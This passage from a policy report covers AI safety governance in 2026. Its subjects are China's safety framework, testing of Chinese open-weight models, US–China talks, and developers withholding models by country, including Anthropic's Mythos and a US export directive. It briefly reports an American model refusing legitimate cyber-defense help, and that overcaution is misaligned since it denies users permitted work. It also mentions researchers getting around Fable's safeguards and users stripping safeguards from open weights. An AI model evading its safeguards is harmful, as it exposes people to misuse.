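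Neither version is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark. Sheehan and Singer expect such guidance to become binding standards faster in China than in the United States. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labeling AI-generated content were in force within about a year. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory's thresholds could therefore become part of national standards.

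### What companies publish and what testers find

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had no published safety framework in mid-2026. Z.ai had, however, indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). The report also found major gaps in the risk assessment disclosures of all three companies, and in those of Meta and xAI.

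Much of the public evidence on Chinese models therefore comes from outside testers. Concordia gives Chinese and foreign models a risk index for each type of risk it monitors. In the first year of data, the highest index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those for models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen family rose sharply early on and then fell, at least for cyberattacks.

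AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so a change in method may explain part of the increase.

CAICT tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. An evaluation found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind in safety, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

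Some companies became more careful in the autumn of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and the Kimi models gained limits on offensive hacking. A staged release is better evidence of restraint than a signed pledge because it makes some customers wait. Still, Z.ai had tuned GLM-5.3 for security work. It said its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws and presented the release as a help to defenders, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

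### Paper adoption or supervision by the state

There is a good case that Chinese developers have adopted their safety pledges only on paper. Graylin, who attended the 2026 conference, reports that leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. The regulators who write those rules care most about information security and political content. People close to the regulators told him that misuse of AI for weapons gets comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. CAICT acknowledges the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but gives it medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely to materialize in the near term.

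Several developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them with less computing power for safety tests. The claim is plausible, but developers who want more chips have a reason to make it.

On the other reading, Chinese companies publish little because the state does what company policies do elsewhere. Rules issued in 2023 regulate generative AI before and after release, with a focus on prohibited content. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued measures requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees that review projects. Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because China divides the work among laboratories, universities and standards bodies. A company in this system has less need for its own policy, and might seem presumptuous if it announced which risks the country should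 tolerate.

The second reading fits political content well, because Chinese developers face binding rules there that have no counterpart in the American frameworks. It fits weapons and loss of control much less well, because the state offers voluntary guidance and anonymous test results in those areas. The Cyberspace Administration has also not rushed to write new binding law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as keeping its influence by updating the framework each year instead.

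The second reading would gain support if regulators clearly delayed a model because it failed a test for dangerous capabilities. So far, they have let developers release their strongest models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials may have tested the models and found them safe enough, or they may not have looked for the dangers that concern foreign researchers.

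In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on AI that could limit what developers share abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the government is making clear that it can cut off foreign users, though it is not doing so now. The government appears to want control of a valuable technology, but officials could use the same power to hold back a model they thought dangerous.

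### How open-weight models carry standards abroad

Chinese companies now dominate open-weight AI. Many Chinese laboratories started by building on an American open model, Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. In June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic ability, while American officials were still debating how Anthropic should release its newer models (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

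A model's weights reflect many of its developer's decisions, such as which requests it refuses and how it answers political questions. A Brazilian company that builds on a Chinese model inherits those decisions, although no Brazilian law requires them. CNAS, an American security think tank, warns that Chinese models spread Communist Party ideology and security flaws in this way, and make foreign users dependent on China (CNAS, 2026).

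Users can also retrain their own copies of the model, which lets a careful company add safeguards or a criminal remove them. Strict safety standards therefore spread less reliably than the model's capabilities. The developer cannot recall any of these copies.

Cheap models with weaker safeguards also put pressure on competitors. Graylin and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, defenders turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because an American model had refused to help with cyber defense. The refusal was probably meant to stop attackers, but it turned away a legitimate user. A powerful Chinese release could also help trigger OpenAI's competitor clause, or free Anthropic from its duty to match careful rivals.

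Axios reported in August that some American developers were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese laboratories pressed ahead. The American developers will find it harder to keep delaying releases if they lose many customers as a result.

Foreign customers could push Chinese developers to raise their safety standards. Graylin reports that text-based AI services earn little inside China and that a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. Large buyers could make safety tests a condition of purchase, as carmakers did when they required suppliers to hold ISO 14001 certificates. But this works only if the customer pays the developer, and a company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers may pay the developer nothing.

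American politicians have focused on security and dependence. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs acknowledge that the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. But they call the models' spread a security risk, warn that removing them later would take years, and recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

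The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, so their report is partly an argument for helping American industry. Its evidence that companies have adopted Chinese models is easier to check than its claim about the danger. A ban in federal contracts would be based on a model's country of origin, so it would give Chinese developers no reason to improve their safeguards.

### The US–China dialogue

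In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* notes that little more followed.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to start a dialogue on it. Trump said they had talked about "standard guardrails" and possibly working together on them, but they signed no agreement on governing AI, according to The Next Web. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, cites this as a sign that the major powers are starting to agree on the worst dangers. However, the Seoul signatories'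 frameworks show that agreeing on a list of dangers is the easy part.

Bessent had suggested that talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. After the Shanghai conference in July, Triolo still expected the first substantive meeting to take place in September. That month the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

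The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

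The two governments may also want different things from the talks. In an earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, China seemed to see the dialogue mainly as part of steadying the wider relationship, while Washington treated it as a specialized channel for managing security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The governments would also have to carry out anything their leaders agree on, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither side can do much without agencies able to test models, define thresholds and authorize the next step. The public accounts of the 2026 meetings mention no common test or capability threshold for developers in the two countries.

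## AI models withheld from particular countries

Developers sometimes launch an AI model in one country and withhold it from another. They may do this to avoid a local rule, because a government told them to, or because they fear that some customers would misuse the model. Developers may also want to vary their safety measures by country, which is much easier for some parts of a safety policy than for others.

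### Which safety measures can vary by country

| Measure | Can it vary by country? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training choices | Only at high cost | A second version needs its own training and testing |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Little reason to | The result describes the model, whoever uses it |
| Security of model weights | Hardly | A thief needs only one copy and can take it from the worst-protected site |
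| Release dates | Easily | The developer can open accounts one country at a time |
| Filters | Easily | They are separate programs with their own settings |
| Disclosures | Easily, if confidential | One regulator can receive a private report, but anyone can read a public one |
| Incident reports | Easily | Each law sets its own deadline and recipient |
| User rights | Easily | The company can check where a person lives before granting a request |

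OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards against misuse: refusals trained into the model, filters on its output, reviews of suspicious accounts, and different access for different customers. Only the trained refusals are part of the model itself. In June 2026, Anthropic used the other safeguards to turn one underlying model into two products. Fable 5, for the public, had strong filters, while Mythos 5, for vetted security organizations, had fewer. Both companies were sorting customers by risk, but they could use the same controls to sort them by country.

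### Products that companies kept out of Europe

In 2024 Meta halted its plans to launch AI products in Europe after the privacy group noyb argued that training on users' public data without their explicit consent violated the GDPR. Noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, replied that Meta could launch with valid consent and "just chooses not to do so", as The Decoder reported.

Meta's assistant reached 41 European countries in March 2025 after a delay, with fewer features than elsewhere. Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* reports that the company blamed the delay on Europe's "complex regulatory system". The Day After AI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the European version handled only text and had not been trained on Meta's own data about EU users.

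Meta also used licences to restrict its open-weight Llama models in the EU. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights over the multimodal versions, which accept images as well as text. The Llama 4 licence did the same in 2025. Both licences made an exception for people who only use a product built on the models. A French start-up therefore could not build an assistant on these models, but a French shopper could use one built by an American company. This exception suggests that Meta was limiting its own legal risk, since it still let the models' output reach Europeans.

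Other delays were shorter or had different causes. OpenAI left out the EU when it extended Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to more countries in February 2025. Operator arrived there within three weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). Switzerland, which is not an EU member, got it at the same time, so OpenAI may have based the timing on region as well as law.

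In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple said the Commission's reading of the law would expose users' data to other companies' assistants, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual launch over 18 months. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reported that the Commission's spokesman said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption and that the decision was "Apple's only". This was the second European delay for Apple's AI features, and *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported that this one had no end date.

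Delayed or blocked releases attract attention but are a minority. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports on a study that found companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language-model releases in Europe compared with the United States.

The disputes were about privacy and competition law. None of these companies said it was withholding a model to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities, and a developer that has already tested a model for its American launch would gain little by doing so.

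### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later. By then it had explained more about how it used personal data, asked Italian users to confirm their age, and given people across Europe a way to object to the use of their data in training. None of these changes required a new model. A few days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI also began letting users everywhere turn off their chat history, though the Italian order may not have been the reason.

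The authority had less success with DeepSeek than with OpenAI, which had a reason to negotiate because it wanted to keep its Italian customers. In January 2025 the authority asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what they did with personal data. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

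### Anthropic's limits on Mythos

Anthropic feared misuse of its Mythos model, so on 7 April 2026 it gave a preview to about 50 partners in a program called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model. Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

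Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, which it chose for how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, an attack might affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic said that a general release would need stronger safeguards than, as far as it knew, any developer yet had.

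Anthropic did not select partners by country, but European governments still felt excluded. The Next Web reported that euro area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments relied on, but no European institution could see the findings. Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

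### The June export-control directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

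Websites can usually estimate a user's location but not their nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, every model, including several weaker ones, could write the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report. These results support Anthropic's account, though the company had an interest in the outcome.

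The legal basis was also doubtful. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. That rule would fit a transfer of model weights well, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The article adds that the letter cited a provision on military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but restricted people from every country.

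The department could answer that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its replies. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, which the department withdrew a week later.

### How access returned

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

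European officials waited longer for access. On 1 July the Commission said the offer to ENISA had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after the offer, but did not get the newer version 5.1. Britain's AI safety institute, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, did not get version 5.1 either, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company or Washington was responsible.

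In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after government testing. Until then, American companies without approval had to wait just as foreign ones did.

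### Telling the motives apart

| Motive | Clearest case | Who loses access | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a rule | Meta's Llama licences | People and companies in the rule's territory | The company complies, or the rule changes |
| Obeying a government | Commerce Department's directive | Whoever the government names, and sometimes others | The government relents |
| Limiting misuse | Mythos Preview | Everyone the developer has not vetted, in any country | Better safeguards or wider vetting |

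Companies often have more than one motive for limiting a model's release. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limits on GPT-5.6 as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's order. OpenAI said that uncertainty about the model's abilities was one reason for a phased release, but it also objected to the government's process and did not want that process to become normal. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

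The request would still have been hard to refuse, because Anthropic had lost its best products overnight two weeks earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

A company's stated motive also deserves some suspicion, because blaming a rule puts pressure on the government that wrote it. Schrems and the Commission both argued that the company in question could have launched lawfully.

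### Whether withholding a product weakens a strict rule

A company that gives up European sales to avoid a rule must expect someone to enforce it, and in that sense its withdrawal shows that the rule binds. But the company can carry on as before everywhere else, so the rule has no Brussels effect.

How a product's absence ends is better evidence of a rule's effects than the absence itself. Meta returned to Europe with a reduced assistant, so European law changed the product there without obviously changing it for Americans. ChatGPT's return to Italy brought new rights for people across Europe, a wider but still regional effect. If the Commission gave Apple the exemption it wants, Europe would be weakening its own rule to get the product. The Commission has refused so far, but a long absence gives companies a strong argument for exemptions because Europe is already worried about its competitiveness.

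The American directive cut off Americans as well as foreigners, which made it economically harmful to the United States. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have shaken confidence in the country's whole AI industry.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If developers build such controls, Washington could cut off foreign customers in the future without inconveniencing American ones, and might do so more readily.

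European regulators have some leverage over developers. Before ENISA got access to Mythos, IAPP reported that the Commission's spokesman had said the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August. ENISA got access after those powers took effect, although the Commission credited "constructive collaboration". The AI Act gives the Commission the most influence over companies that want to sell in Europe, so it has less influence over a developer that keeps its most dangerous model off the market.

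### Why open-weight release defeats division by country

A developer can set release dates and filters by country only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, a user in a restricted country can download them from a website abroad or get a copy from a friend, without the developer's filters or account checks. A licence like Llama's can still deter a European company with careful lawyers, but it cannot stop anyone from running the model.

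Export controls have a similar gap. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the American rules exempt software already widely available, so a government would probably have to act before a developer published the weights.

Restricting one company's model also does little if another company has published a comparable one. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could identify the same software flaws that Fable had in the Amazon report. Mythos was more capable, but Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models of its class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If one of them publishes the weights of such a model, vetting Mythos users will no longer keep that ability from anyone.
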